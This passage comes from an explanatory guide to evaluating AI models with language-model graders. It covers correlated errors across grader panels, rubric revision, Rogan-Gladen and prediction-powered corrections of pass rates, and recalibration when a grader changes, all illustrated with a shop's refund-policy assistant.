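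The best single model was right on 71.8% of items, and on two other datasets the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison is a little unfair to panels, because a developer needs human labels to know which model is best. The nine models averaged about 67.5%, so the panel did protect against choosing a poor model. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, where the reference answer is less certain. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel had only 2.7 effective votes.

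Models that get a question wrong tend to choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right.

A common remedy is to choose models from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that shows how much this can help. If two graders pass shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the wrong replies, and the correlation between these errors is *ρ*, then

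share that both pass = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two graders each passed half of the wrong replies, as the refund grader does, and their errors were independent, 25% of wrong replies would get past both. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the average correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families. With those correlations, 34% of wrong replies would get past two graders from the same family, and 31.5% would get past two from different families. Choosing the second grader from a different family would therefore catch only one more of the shop's 40 wrong replies.

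In that test, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when the models came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. Measured another way, the figure was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within one (8.4%). Both results come from classifiers that read the models' internal activity, so written verdicts may behave differently. Kohli's correlations, which come from written verdicts, were only slightly higher within families than across them.

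Models with different designs can still make the same mistakes. In their study of decision models, Rao and Callison-Burch tested two systems, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven sets of outputs and looked at three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have done so, based on how often each model gave that answer on comparable items. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

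Some of these errors may not be clear-cut. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters had disagreed. Because the models' errors overlapped, they could correct little in one another's verdicts. When a decision model answered the easy cases and passed doubtful ones to a language model, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 points over the best single grader, even with the cut-off chosen on the test data. No panel that combined the graders' verdicts was more accurate than its best member by a statistically significant margin.

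### When graders agree with each other more than with people

Shared errors can also take the form of a shared standard that differs from people's. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, studied 42 graders on questions and answers in eight Indic languages. One of their two benchmarks covers everyday life, health and finance, and has separate ratings from three people on each of 1,182 items. Five of the graders scored those items, with these average correlations:

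| Criterion | Two graders | Two people | A grader and a person | Last figure as a share of agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linguistic acceptability** | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 | 58% |
| **Hallucinations** | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 | 66% |
| **Task quality** | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 | 88% |

All the correlations are between individual raters, so the graders gain no advantage from being compared with an average of human scores. On the first two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the graders agreed with one another about as much as people did, but they agreed with people much less. Agreement between graders is therefore not enough to show that they can replace people. Most of the gap disappeared on task quality, which measures whether an answer meets requirements that a reader can verify.

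Because only one criterion was verifiable, it is hard to know whether verifiability was the reason. The gap between the graders' agreement with one another and with people also varied by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu. On the other benchmark, which covers health advice, the graders' kappa when choosing between two answers was 0.445 with one another and 0.128 with people. Examples from the study suggest this was partly because the graders rewarded medically complete answers, while people also cared about whether the advice was affordable and reassuring.

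Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether averaging more graders would help. They report the results as angles, which convert to the following approximate correlations with the average of two people:

| Criterion | One grader | Two graders | Five graders | Unlimited graders (extrapolated) | A third person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Linguistic acceptability** | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
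| **Hallucinations** | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| **Task quality** | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Averaging the graders' scores helped considerably on every criterion. On task quality, two graders together did better than another person. On the subjective criteria, five graders came close to one person but fell short, and the projected gains from adding more are small. Averaging can reduce the effect of each grader's quirks, but it doesn't remove preferences the graders share.

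Low agreement between people can exaggerate this pattern. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three graders had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41 on how comprehensive legal answers were, while three people had an alpha of only 0.09. Each grader's correlation with the people's average was between 0.16 and 0.33. When people agree this little, even an excellent grader might not match their average well.

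### Using disagreement to change the rubric

If several graders disagree about a criterion, its wording may be unclear. A developer could use such disagreement to repair a rubric without human labels, and *Agreement Without Alignment* tests that idea. Han and Kim split each rubric into clauses and had five graders from three companies apply them to a development sample. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses the graders disagreed on most, up to half of the clauses for each quality they were judging.

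On SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts, the rewriting raised the graders' agreement with one another, measured by alpha, by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Their agreement with the experts, measured by Kendall's tau, changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). A small improvement in agreement with the experts is still possible, but there was no sign of one as large as the rise in alpha.

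Rewriting almost any clause and adding examples might make graders agree more. As a control, Han and Kim had the same model, with the same instructions, rewrite an equal number of clauses chosen at random from those it had left alone. The graders' alpha was 0.074 higher with the targeted edits than with the random ones, so disagreement had identified clauses that the graders read differently. Yet agreement with people was slightly lower with the targeted edits than with the random ones on all three datasets, although each difference could be due to chance.

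Neither of the other two datasets showed a benefit that met the requirements Han and Kim had set in advance. On dialogue replies, alpha rose by 0.027, less than their minimum of 0.05. On HealthBench, it fell by 0.012, but the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the test items, so this was a weak test of the method.

The refund rubric shows how graders can come to agree on the wrong reading. Suppose the time-limit criterion does not yet specify whether "about a month" passes, and the graders split three to two. A model then rewrites the criterion to accept approximate limits, and all five graders pass the reply, although the shop wants it to fail. The split showed that the wording was ambiguous, but only someone who knew what the shop wanted could choose the right reading. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then resolving them with a small set of human labels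 or the original instructions to raters.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, drop disputed criteria instead of rewriting them. They give each criterion the score

(1 + outputs on which all graders agree) / (2 + all outputs graded)

and keep it if the score is at least 0.80 in their strictest setting. If three graders agreed on 18 of 20 outputs, the score would be 19/22, or 0.86, and the criterion would stay. If they agreed on 15, the score would be 0.73 and it would go. On JudgmentBench, a legal benchmark with human labels, this raised the graders' kappa with people from 0.604 to 0.743.

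This is evidence that agreement among graders can help predict agreement with people. However, part of the gain may come from removing the hardest questions, since the higher kappa covers only the criteria that remained. If graders often disagreed about whether a refund reply adds a promise that is not in the policy, the shop could raise its kappa by dropping that criterion, but the graders would then no longer check for such promises. The graders also shared a bias toward passing items that the filter did not remove. They passed 55.6 to 62.9% of the legal items, while people passed 47.1%. Chen and colleagues' other improvements in agreement used labels from a model, so they are not evidence of agreement with people.

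### When a panel helps

Panels work best when each grader is usually right and its remaining mistakes are partly random. For example, *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design reviews, had three models judge every criterion three times and took the majority of the nine verdicts. Two people labelled 852 of the same decisions. On average, a single model verdict matched one person's labels 91.3% of the time and the other's 88.5%, while the panel matched them 92.4% and 89.7% of the time. The two people agreed with each other on 89.6%, so a single verdict already agreed with each person about as often as the other person did. Using nine verdicts instead of one raised agreement by about one percentage point.

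A panel of graders can outperform its best member even when the graders' errors are correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product data for online shops, 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but together they outperformed every individual grader. Error correlations were 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt.

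For the refund question, the shop's main problem is wrong replies that pass, so a majority vote would be the wrong rule. The shop could instead use two graders and fail a reply if either grader fails it. If both have the refund grader's error rates and their errors correlate at 0.36, specificity would rise from 0.50 to 0.66, while sensitivity would fall only from 0.95 to 0.92. The gain depends on the correlation, which the shop can measure only on replies that people have labelled.

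A panel can also help people find difficult replies. When graders disagree about a reply, at least one must be wrong, so those replies are a good place to look for gaps in the rubric. But people should also read some of the replies on which every grader agrees, because a check based on disagreement can't flag an error that all the graders share. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that agreement between models worked well as a check on science problems with definite answers, but the whole panel went wrong on four of 198 problems because the models shared a wrong convention or assumption.

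If people read 60 random replies that every grader passed and found no errors, the 95% Wilson interval for the share that are wrong would still extend to 6%. To use the panel's score, the shop should treat the panel as a single grader and calculate its sensitivity and specificity on the calibration set. It can use the 200 human labels it already has, provided it did not use them to choose the panel's members or voting rule.

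## Correcting a reported score for the grader's known errors

Once the shop knows its grader's error rates, it can either change individual verdicts or correct only the overall pass rate. To change verdicts, it learns from the human labels which grader outputs usually go with a correct reply. This is useful when somebody acts on each verdict, for example by rewriting every reply that fails. Correcting the rate gives a better estimate of how many of the 1,000 unlabelled replies are right, but doesn't identify which ones. *DIAL* (2026), a method for aligning graders with human preferences, draws the same distinction between scoring each item and estimating a total.

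### Learning to change individual verdicts

People passed 152 of the 172 replies that the grader passed (88%) and 8 of the 28 that it failed (29%). The grader's verdict is therefore still the best guess at how people would judge a reply. To improve on it, the shop needs more information about each reply than a pass or fail, such as separate scores on several criteria.

Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *SAJA*, use such scores. The grader reads each output once and returns a score for every quality in a fixed rubric. A small statistical model, trained on outputs that people have labelled, then predicts the human verdict from those scores. For each pair of answers in MT-Bench, the small model receives 14 numbers, seven for each answer. Kola and colleagues compared this with the raw grader and with a simpler mapping that starts from a single score:

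| Test | Raw grader | Mapping from one score | Mapping from several scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MT-Bench, accuracy** | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| **SummEval, rank correlation with people** | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| **SummEval, typical error in points** | 1.46 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| **Rated conversations, accuracy** | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

On SummEval, the mapping from one score cut the typical error by almost two-thirds without improving the rank correlation. This is expected, because such a mapping changes the scores but not their order. A mapping from several scores can change the order too, but on the conversations it was less accurate than the raw grader.

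Kola and colleagues say that 100 to 500 human labels are typically enough. Their results support this for SummEval, where a fifth of the labels gave a correlation of 0.78, compared with 0.81 for all of them. But on MT-Bench, the small model trained on a fifth of the labels, which is more than 400, did no better than chance, so the shop could not count on its 200 labels being enough.

Simpler mappings need less data. *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments* (2025) fits one to a small labelled set and reports better agreement with people across 29 tasks. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) matches scores by percentile, so the grader's 70th-percentile score becomes the 70th-percentile human score. This corrects a grader that is too harsh or too lenient overall, but a reply the grader ranked too high stays ranked too high.

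A mapping can also show which verdicts need a human check. On MT-Bench, Kola and colleagues could accept the 44% of verdicts their model was most confident about, and 99.6% of those were right. If they measured this on the fifth of the data they had set aside for testing, that is one mistake in about 230 verdicts, so the true error rate could easily be several times higher.

Whichever mapping the shop chooses, the new verdicts will still contain errors, which the shop has to measure on labels it did not use for training. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the two repairs as complementary. A better grader has higher sensitivity and specificity, and correcting the overall rate can account for the remaining errors.

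### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The raw pass rate equals (1 − specificity) + J × true pass rate. Solving this for the true pass rate gives

true pass rate = (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

For the shop's 1,000 unlabelled replies, the corrected pass rate is (0.86 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.45 = 0.80. Rogan and Gladen devised this correction for medical tests in 1978. It can also raise a score. If the refund grader had passed 94% of the replies, the corrected rate would be 98%. If it had passed more than 95%, the formula would give a value above 100%, which analysts cap at 100%.

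The corrected rate is uncertain because all three numbers in the formula are estimates. The specificity, for example, comes from only 40 replies and could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.65. With a specificity of 0.35 the corrected rate would be 70%, and with 0.65 it would be 85%. Lee and colleagues combine the three sources of uncertainty in one formula:

variance = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / J²

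Here *r* is the raw pass rate on *n* replies, *t* is the corrected rate, *q*₀ is the specificity measured on *m*₀ replies that people failed, and *q*₁ is the sensitivity measured on *m*₁ replies that people passed. For the refund grader, the three terms in the square brackets are:

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw pass rate** | 0.86 × 0.14 / 1,000 | 0.00012 |
| **Specificity** | 0.20² × 0.50 × 0.50 / 40 | 0.00025 |
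| **Sensitivity** | 0.80² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 160 | 0.00019 |

They add up to 0.00056. Dividing by J², which is 0.2025, gives a variance of 0.00277 and a standard error of 0.053. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, about ±10 points, so the true pass rate is probably between 70% and 90%. For small samples, Lee and colleagues recommend a version that first adds a few imaginary successes and failures to each count. Here it gives almost the same interval.

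The shop could have got a narrower interval from the human labels alone. People passed 160 of the 200 replies they labelled, and the standard error of that share is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200), or 0.028. The interval is then ±5.5 points, a little over half as wide as the corrected one. Grading more replies would not make the corrected interval as narrow, since even an unlimited number of verdicts would only reduce it to ±9 points. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the 200 labels to measure the grader but does not use their most direct evidence, that people passed 80% of a random sample. It also divides every error by J, which for this grader more than doubles it.

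The corrected rate can be less accurate, on average, than the raw one. If the assistant's true pass rate were 85%, the grader would pass about 88% of its replies, and the raw rate would typically be off by 3.4 points. A Rogan-Gladen estimate based on 200 random labels would typically be off by 4.9 points, because the noise it adds outweighs the bias it removes. Fiedler notes that epidemiologists have known about this problem for years. Still, the usual interval around the raw rate doesn't account for bias, so it can exclude the true rate almost every time.

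Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction gives a narrower interval than the same human labels would alone. If grader verdicts are unlimited and sensitivity equals specificity, both must be at least 0.85 when the true pass rate is 50%, and at least 0.89 when it is 80%. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. The older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, so whether the correction narrows the interval depends on the task as well as the grader.

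### Choosing which replies to label

Lee and colleagues also ask how to divide a fixed number of labels between correct and incorrect replies. When sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1, the interval is narrowest if

*m*₀ / *m*₁ ≈ (1 / raw pass rate − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)]

The first factor gives more labels to the more common kind of reply, and the second gives more to the kind that the grader gets wrong more often. The error rates come from a small pilot, for example with ten replies of each kind. For the refund grader the ratio is 0.163 × √10, or 0.51, which means 68 incorrect replies and 132 correct ones instead of 40 and 160. (The refund grader's specificity is far from 1, but an exact calculation gives a similar split.)

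The interval narrows only slightly, from ±10.3 points to ±9.7. Even this gain is hard to get, because a person has to label replies to find the incorrect ones. If one reply in five is incorrect, the shop would have to label about 340 random replies to find 68 incorrect ones. Those 340 human labels would give an interval of ±4.3 points without the grader. The rule is more useful to a team that already has a large stock of labelled outputs and only has to run the grader on them.

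Lee and colleagues report that about 200 labels, split equally, give an interval shorter than 0.1 when the raw pass rate is 0.3, the specificity 0.7 and the sensitivity 0.9. This figure is easy to misread because the corrected rate is (0.3 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, which is zero. Half of the interval would lie below zero, and cutting it off there makes it look short. Even so, their formula gives an interval from 0 to about 0.13 for these numbers, so 200 labels seems slightly too few. For the refund grader, a total width of 0.1 would take about 670 random labels and unlimited verdicts, whereas about 250 human labels would be enough without the grader.

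### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference avoids the main weakness of the Rogan-Gladen correction. It starts from the human pass rate and uses the grader only to check whether the labelled sample was unusually easy or hard. The estimate is

human pass rate + λ × (raw pass rate on the unlabelled replies − raw pass rate on the labelled replies)

The shop's grader passed 86% of both groups, so the two samples look alike and the estimate stays at 80%. Suppose instead that the grader had passed only 82% of the 1,000 unlabelled replies. The labelled replies would seem slightly better than the rest, probably by luck, and with a weight λ of 0.5 the estimate would drop to 78%.

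In the plain form of the method, λ is 1. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance as

variance = *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + [share of verdicts that differ − (human pass rate − *r*)²] / *m*

where *m* is the number of labelled replies. The refund grader and the people gave different verdicts on 14% of replies, so the variance is 0.00012 + (0.14 − 0.06²) / 200, or 0.00080. The interval is ±5.55 points, compared with ±5.54 for the human labels alone. All 1,000 verdicts have contributed nothing.

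The plain form trusts this grader too much. It moves the estimate by a full point whenever the grader's pass rates differ by a point, but a reply that the grader passes is only 60 percentage points more likely to be correct than one that it fails (88% against 29%). The best weight takes this into account:

λ = [*n* / (*n* + *m*)] × (share correct among passes − share correct among fails)

This is (1,000 / 1,200) × 0.60, or 0.50. With this weight, the variance becomes

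variance = *t*(1 − *t*)/*m* × [1 − ρ² × *n* / (*n* + *m*)]

where *t* is the human pass rate and ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0. The refund grader's ρ² is 0.27. The variance is 0.0008 × (1 − 0.27 × 0.833) = 0.00062, and the interval is ±4.9 points.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Raw pass rate** | 86% | ±2.2 points, around the wrong value |
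| **Rogan-Gladen** | 80% | ±10.3 points |
| **Human labels alone** | 80% | ±5.5 points |
| **Prediction-powered, λ = 1** | 80% | ±5.6 points |
| **Prediction-powered, best λ** | 80% | ±4.9 points |

A different formula would not improve much on ±4.9. Chen and colleagues prove that, for pass-or-fail verdicts and large samples, no standard method is more precise on the same data than the version with the best λ. They also prove that the plain form is always at least as precise as Rogan-Gladen. Both results assume that the labelled replies are a random sample of all the replies.

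Chen and colleagues compared the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, estimating how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rival models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the graders, and the methods used human votes for only a tenth of each set. Rogan-Gladen gave 90% intervals 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which barely narrows down a rate between 0 and 1. The intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide with the plain prediction-powered method and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with the best weight.

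Still, a tenth of each set was only 41 to 49 votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. The prediction-powered method apparently did not reduce the number of human labels needed here. This is not surprising, since the graders' J was between 0.14 and 0.46 and there were so few votes for estimating the weight.

When outputs are scored on a scale, a single weight may not be enough, because the difference between a 4 and a 5 from the grader may correspond to a larger difference in human scores than the difference between a 2 and a 3. The evaluator can instead estimate the average human score for each grader score, apply this mapping to every output, and use the labelled outputs to correct the remaining average error. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, this gave narrower intervals than a single weight when the relationship between grader and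 human scores was not linear.

The Rogan-Gladen correction also extends to rating scales, with a table of how often the grader gives each score to items with each human score replacing sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers rated from "strong reject" to "strong accept" by a grader that favoured the middle of the scale. The grader rated 312 papers "weak accept" on average instead of the correct 250, and the correction reduced this to 265. But the corrected counts varied two to five times as much between repetitions as the uncorrected ones, and a longer scale needs labelled examples of every score.

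### How good the grader has to be

The formula for the best-weighted variance can also be read as a number of human labels. A grader with a squared correlation of ρ² makes *m* labels as informative as

*m* / [1 − ρ² × *n* / (*n* + *m*)]

labels would be without it. For the refund grader this is about 258, so 1,000 grader verdicts are worth 58 more human labels, or roughly two hours of reading at two minutes a reply. Even a million verdicts would be worth only 74. The table shows what 200 human labels would be worth with other graders, if people pass 80% of replies:

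| Squared correlation with people | Worth, with 1,000 verdicts | 95% interval | Worth, with unlimited verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.20** | 240 labels | ±5.1 points | 250 labels |
| **0.27 (refund grader)** | 258 labels | ±4.9 points | 274 labels |
| **0.40** | 300 labels | ±4.5 points | 333 labels |
| **0.60** | 400 labels | ±3.9 points | 500 labels |
| **0.80** | 600 labels | ±3.2 points | 1,000 labels |

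Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to find when the effort is worthwhile, and suggests a squared correlation of at least 0.4, which corresponded to a kappa of about 0.6 for pass-or-fail verdicts. Arawjo considers a grader not worth using for this purpose if its squared correlation is below 0.2 (a kappa of about 0.43). The refund grader falls between these two thresholds. If its sensitivity stayed at 0.95, its specificity would have to rise from 0.50 to about 0.65 to reach a squared correlation of 0.4. Making the grader better at recognising wrong replies would therefore improve the shop's estimate more than running it on more replies.

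Another limit applies even to very good graders. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a grader is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can help more than doubling the number of human labels would. The savings in their experiments were smaller still. The limit matters most to developers testing a new model that may be better than every available grader. The shop's case is different because its grader is right on 86% of replies and its assistant on 80%, but the correction still helps much less than doubling its labels would.

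Scores still need correcting when the grader agrees closely with people. Arawjo simulated comparisons between two equally good systems, using graders with various biases. A sound statistical test should report a difference in about 5% of such comparisons. With one biased grader, whose kappa with people was 0.81, tests on the uncorrected verdicts reported a difference in about 37%. For scores on a scale, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range that many researchers treat as proof that a grader is safe to use. This is probably because random errors hide a noisy grader's bias, while a precise grader repeats the same small bias so consistently that it looks like a real difference.

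Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition and regards 15 as the minimum. Perfect agreement between the grader and the labels on a set that small is a problem because the correction then treats the grader as error-free. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary replies to the labelled set, one that the grader wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails, and disclosing the addition.

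### When the new replies have a different pass rate

Rogan-Gladen's weaker assumption may justify its wide intervals. It requires only that the grader's sensitivity and specificity be the same on the labelled and unlabelled replies, while prediction-powered inference also requires the two groups to have the same true pass rate. Lee and colleagues argue that the weaker assumption suits the common practice of labelling one set of replies and then using the same grader and prompt on new batches for months.

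Suppose the assistant gets worse after the shop has collected its 200 labels, and its true pass rate falls from 80% to 60%. If the grader's error rates stay the same, it will pass 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 77% of the new replies. With the old labels, the methods would give these estimates on average:

| Method | Estimate when the true rate is 60% |
|---|---|
| **Rogan-Gladen** | 60% |
| **Prediction-powered, λ = 1** | 71% |
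| **Prediction-powered, λ = 0.5** | 76% |
| **Old human labels alone** | 80% |

The more precise methods are wrong here because they treat the old 80% as evidence about the new replies. If the shop labels a random sample from the new batch, the prediction-powered estimate is again the better choice.

Lee and colleagues' assumption can also fail. If a grader is more lenient with long replies than with short ones, its overall error rates will change when the assistant starts writing longer replies. They suggest estimating the error rates separately for short and long replies, correcting each group, and then combining the results. This works only for differences the shop has thought to look for, and it splits an already small number of failed replies into smaller groups.

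### Comparing two systems

Developers are most tempted to assume equal error rates when they compare two systems, because the assumption halves the labelling. The shop has labels for assistant A and is deciding whether to replace it with the more fluent assistant B. B is right only 75% of the time, but its raw pass rate is 90% because the grader misses more of its errors. If the shop corrects B's score with the error rates it measured on A, it gets (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) / 0.45, or about 89%. That would put B 9 points ahead of A, up from 4 points in the raw scores, although B is actually 5 points worse.

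This follows from the arithmetic. When two systems share one set of error rates, the specificity cancels out, and

corrected difference = raw difference / J

Applying the same correction to every system can never reverse a wrong ranking and can only widen the gap between their scores. Fiedler shows that switching to prediction-powered inference does not help, because it becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction when its labels come from another system.

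Fiedler measured how badly this can go wrong on the MMLU-Pro exam questions. The grader, Mistral Large, read the reasoning that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B had written for each question, without their final answers, and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct one. An answer key supplied the true labels. A third of the questions served for calibration and the rest for testing. The shared correction used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were the existing system and Gemma the newcomer. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

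| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| **True difference** | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| **Raw verdicts** | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| **Rogan-Gladen, shared labels** | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| **Rogan-Gladen, separate labels** | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| **Prediction-powered, separate labels** | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

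On biology, Gemma was the better model, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind Qwen, with an interval far from zero. The correction divided the raw difference of −12.7 points by 0.38, the grader's J for Qwen, but its J for Gemma was only 0.09. Most of the difference in J came from sensitivity, since the grader rejected a quarter of Gemma's correct reasoning and only about 1% of Qwen's.

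Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but with a J of 0.09 the Rogan-Gladen interval became too wide to be useful. The prediction-powered estimate had the right sign but was about 10 points too high, and its interval did not contain the true difference. With a grader this weak, the method gives the grader's verdicts little weight and relies almost entirely on the labelled questions, where Gemma's lead was probably larger by chance. Fiedler concludes that such a poor J is a reason to doubt every estimate rather than to look for a better formula.

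The mathematics results show that checking whether the grader's error rates differ between two models is not a reliable way to decide if one set of labels will do for both. The shared correction put Qwen clearly ahead of Gemma when the two were practically equal, but a developer who had checked the error rates might reasonably have used it. J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference, −0.25 to 0.02, included zero. When models perform this similarly, even a small difference in the grader's error rates is larger than the difference the developer wants to measure.

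The shop should therefore label replies from both assistants, preferably to the same customers' questions. Some questions are harder than others for any assistant, and comparing the two on each question removes that source of noise. If the shop can label only 200 replies, Fiedler's results suggest that labelling 100 from each assistant is better than labelling 200 from one. Fiedler's prediction-powered estimates used as many labels in total as the shared correction, but split them evenly between the two models instead of using them all on Qwen. These estimates were much closer to the truth on both subjects.

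### What to publish with the score

Fiedler and Arawjo each provide a reporting checklist, and the two overlap a good deal. Together they cover every item below except the four counts. The counts are worth adding because a reader can use them to recalculate the grader's sensitivity, specificity, or any other measure of its agreement with people. The right-hand column shows what the shop would report, assuming it didn't use its 200 labels to revise the rubric or prompt.

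| What to publish | Refund example |
|---|---|
| **What the score estimates** | The share of replies that people applying the rubric would pass |
| **The grader** | The exact model version, the full prompt including the rubric, and the settings |
| **The labelled sample** | 200 replies drawn at random from the same period as the 1,000 |
| **The labellers** | Who they were, how well they agreed, and how the shop settled disagreements |
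| **The four counts** | Both passed 152; both failed 20; only the grader passed 20; only people passed 8 |
| **Sensitivity** | 0.95 (0.90 to 0.97) |
| **Specificity** | 0.50 (0.35 to 0.65) |
| **Youden's J** | 0.45 (0.29 to 0.61) |
| **Squared correlation with people** | 0.27, so the 200 labels are worth about 258 |
| **Raw pass rate** | 86% of 1,000 replies |
| **Corrected pass rate** | 80% (75% to 85%), by prediction-powered inference with the best weight |

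The report should also specify which kinds of chance variation the interval covers. The shop's interval covers the random choice of the 200 and the 1,000 replies, but not labellers' mistakes or verdicts that would change if the grader read the same reply again. To compare two assistants, the shop would report the sensitivity, specificity and J for each, the difference between the two values of J with its interval, and whether both corrections used the same labels.

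If there is room for only one sentence, the shop could write, "We estimate that 80% of replies state the refund policy correctly (95% interval 75% to 85%), based on 200 human-labelled replies and a model-based grader's verdicts on 1,000 more."

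## When a calibration stops holding

The shop's sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.50 describe one version of one grader, with one prompt and rubric, on replies that one assistant wrote in one period, compared with the verdicts of one group of labellers. If any of these changes, both figures may be wrong, and so may the corrected pass rate. The shop does not always have to start again, because some changes leave its human labels valid:

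| What changes | What stays valid | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| **The grader's version, prompt or settings** | The replies and their human labels | Run the new grader on the labelled replies and count its errors |
| **The meaning of a criterion** | The replies | Have people relabel every reply the change could affect, then run the grader with the new wording |
| **The assistant or its customers** | The rubric | Label a new random sample and run the grader on it |
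| **The labellers** | The replies and the grader's verdicts | Have the new labellers label some old replies without seeing the old labels, then compare |

A change of grader is the cheapest to check, since it takes only 200 new verdicts from a model. The other three need people.

### A new grader

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers, used to check responses for factual accuracy. When a vendor upgraded the underlying model, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in one day. The responses had not become worse, but the team had to investigate to find that out.

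A smaller shift is easier to mistake for a real change. Suppose the provider of the shop's grader releases a new version, and the shop runs it on the 200 labelled replies:

| | Only the old version was right | Only the new version is right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **160 correct replies** | 12 | 2 | Sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.89 |
| **40 wrong replies** | 2 | 8 | Specificity rises from 0.50 to 0.65 |

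The raw pass rate drops from 86% to 78% on the same replies. The shop can check whether the versions really differ with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the verdicts that changed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 8 to 2 about 11% of the time. The loss of sensitivity is therefore fairly certain, but the gain in specificity is not. Pooling the two rows would give an unremarkable split of 14 to 10 and hide both changes. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) uses this test to compare versions of a rubric, and separately reports the share of correct outputs passed and the share of flawed outputs caught.

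A developer might hope to join old and new scores by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues show why this can fail. They used the open model Gemma-4-31B to grade answers to HealthBench's medical questions, whereas OpenAI's published scores come from GPT-4.1. One model, gpt-oss-120b, had scores from both, and Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also had a third grader score their copies of its answers:

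| Grader | Full set | Hard questions | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| **Gemma-4-31B** | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| **Qwen3-30B-A3B** | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

Physicians wrote some of HealthBench's criteria for a single conversation each, while its 34 consensus criteria apply to many conversations. As a grader, Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria and stricter on the consensus criteria. Its full-set score was 6.9 points too high and its consensus score was 6.4 points too low. Subtracting 6.9 points from both would correct the full-set score but leave the consensus score 13.3 points too low.

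OpenAI graded a different set of answers from the same model, so some of the gap could come from the answers. This is unlikely to explain much of it, because on the full and hard sets Gemma gave higher scores to answers written with little reasoning than OpenAI gave to answers written with a lot. Gemma and Qwen graded identical answers, and their scores still differed by 5.9 to 15.8 points.

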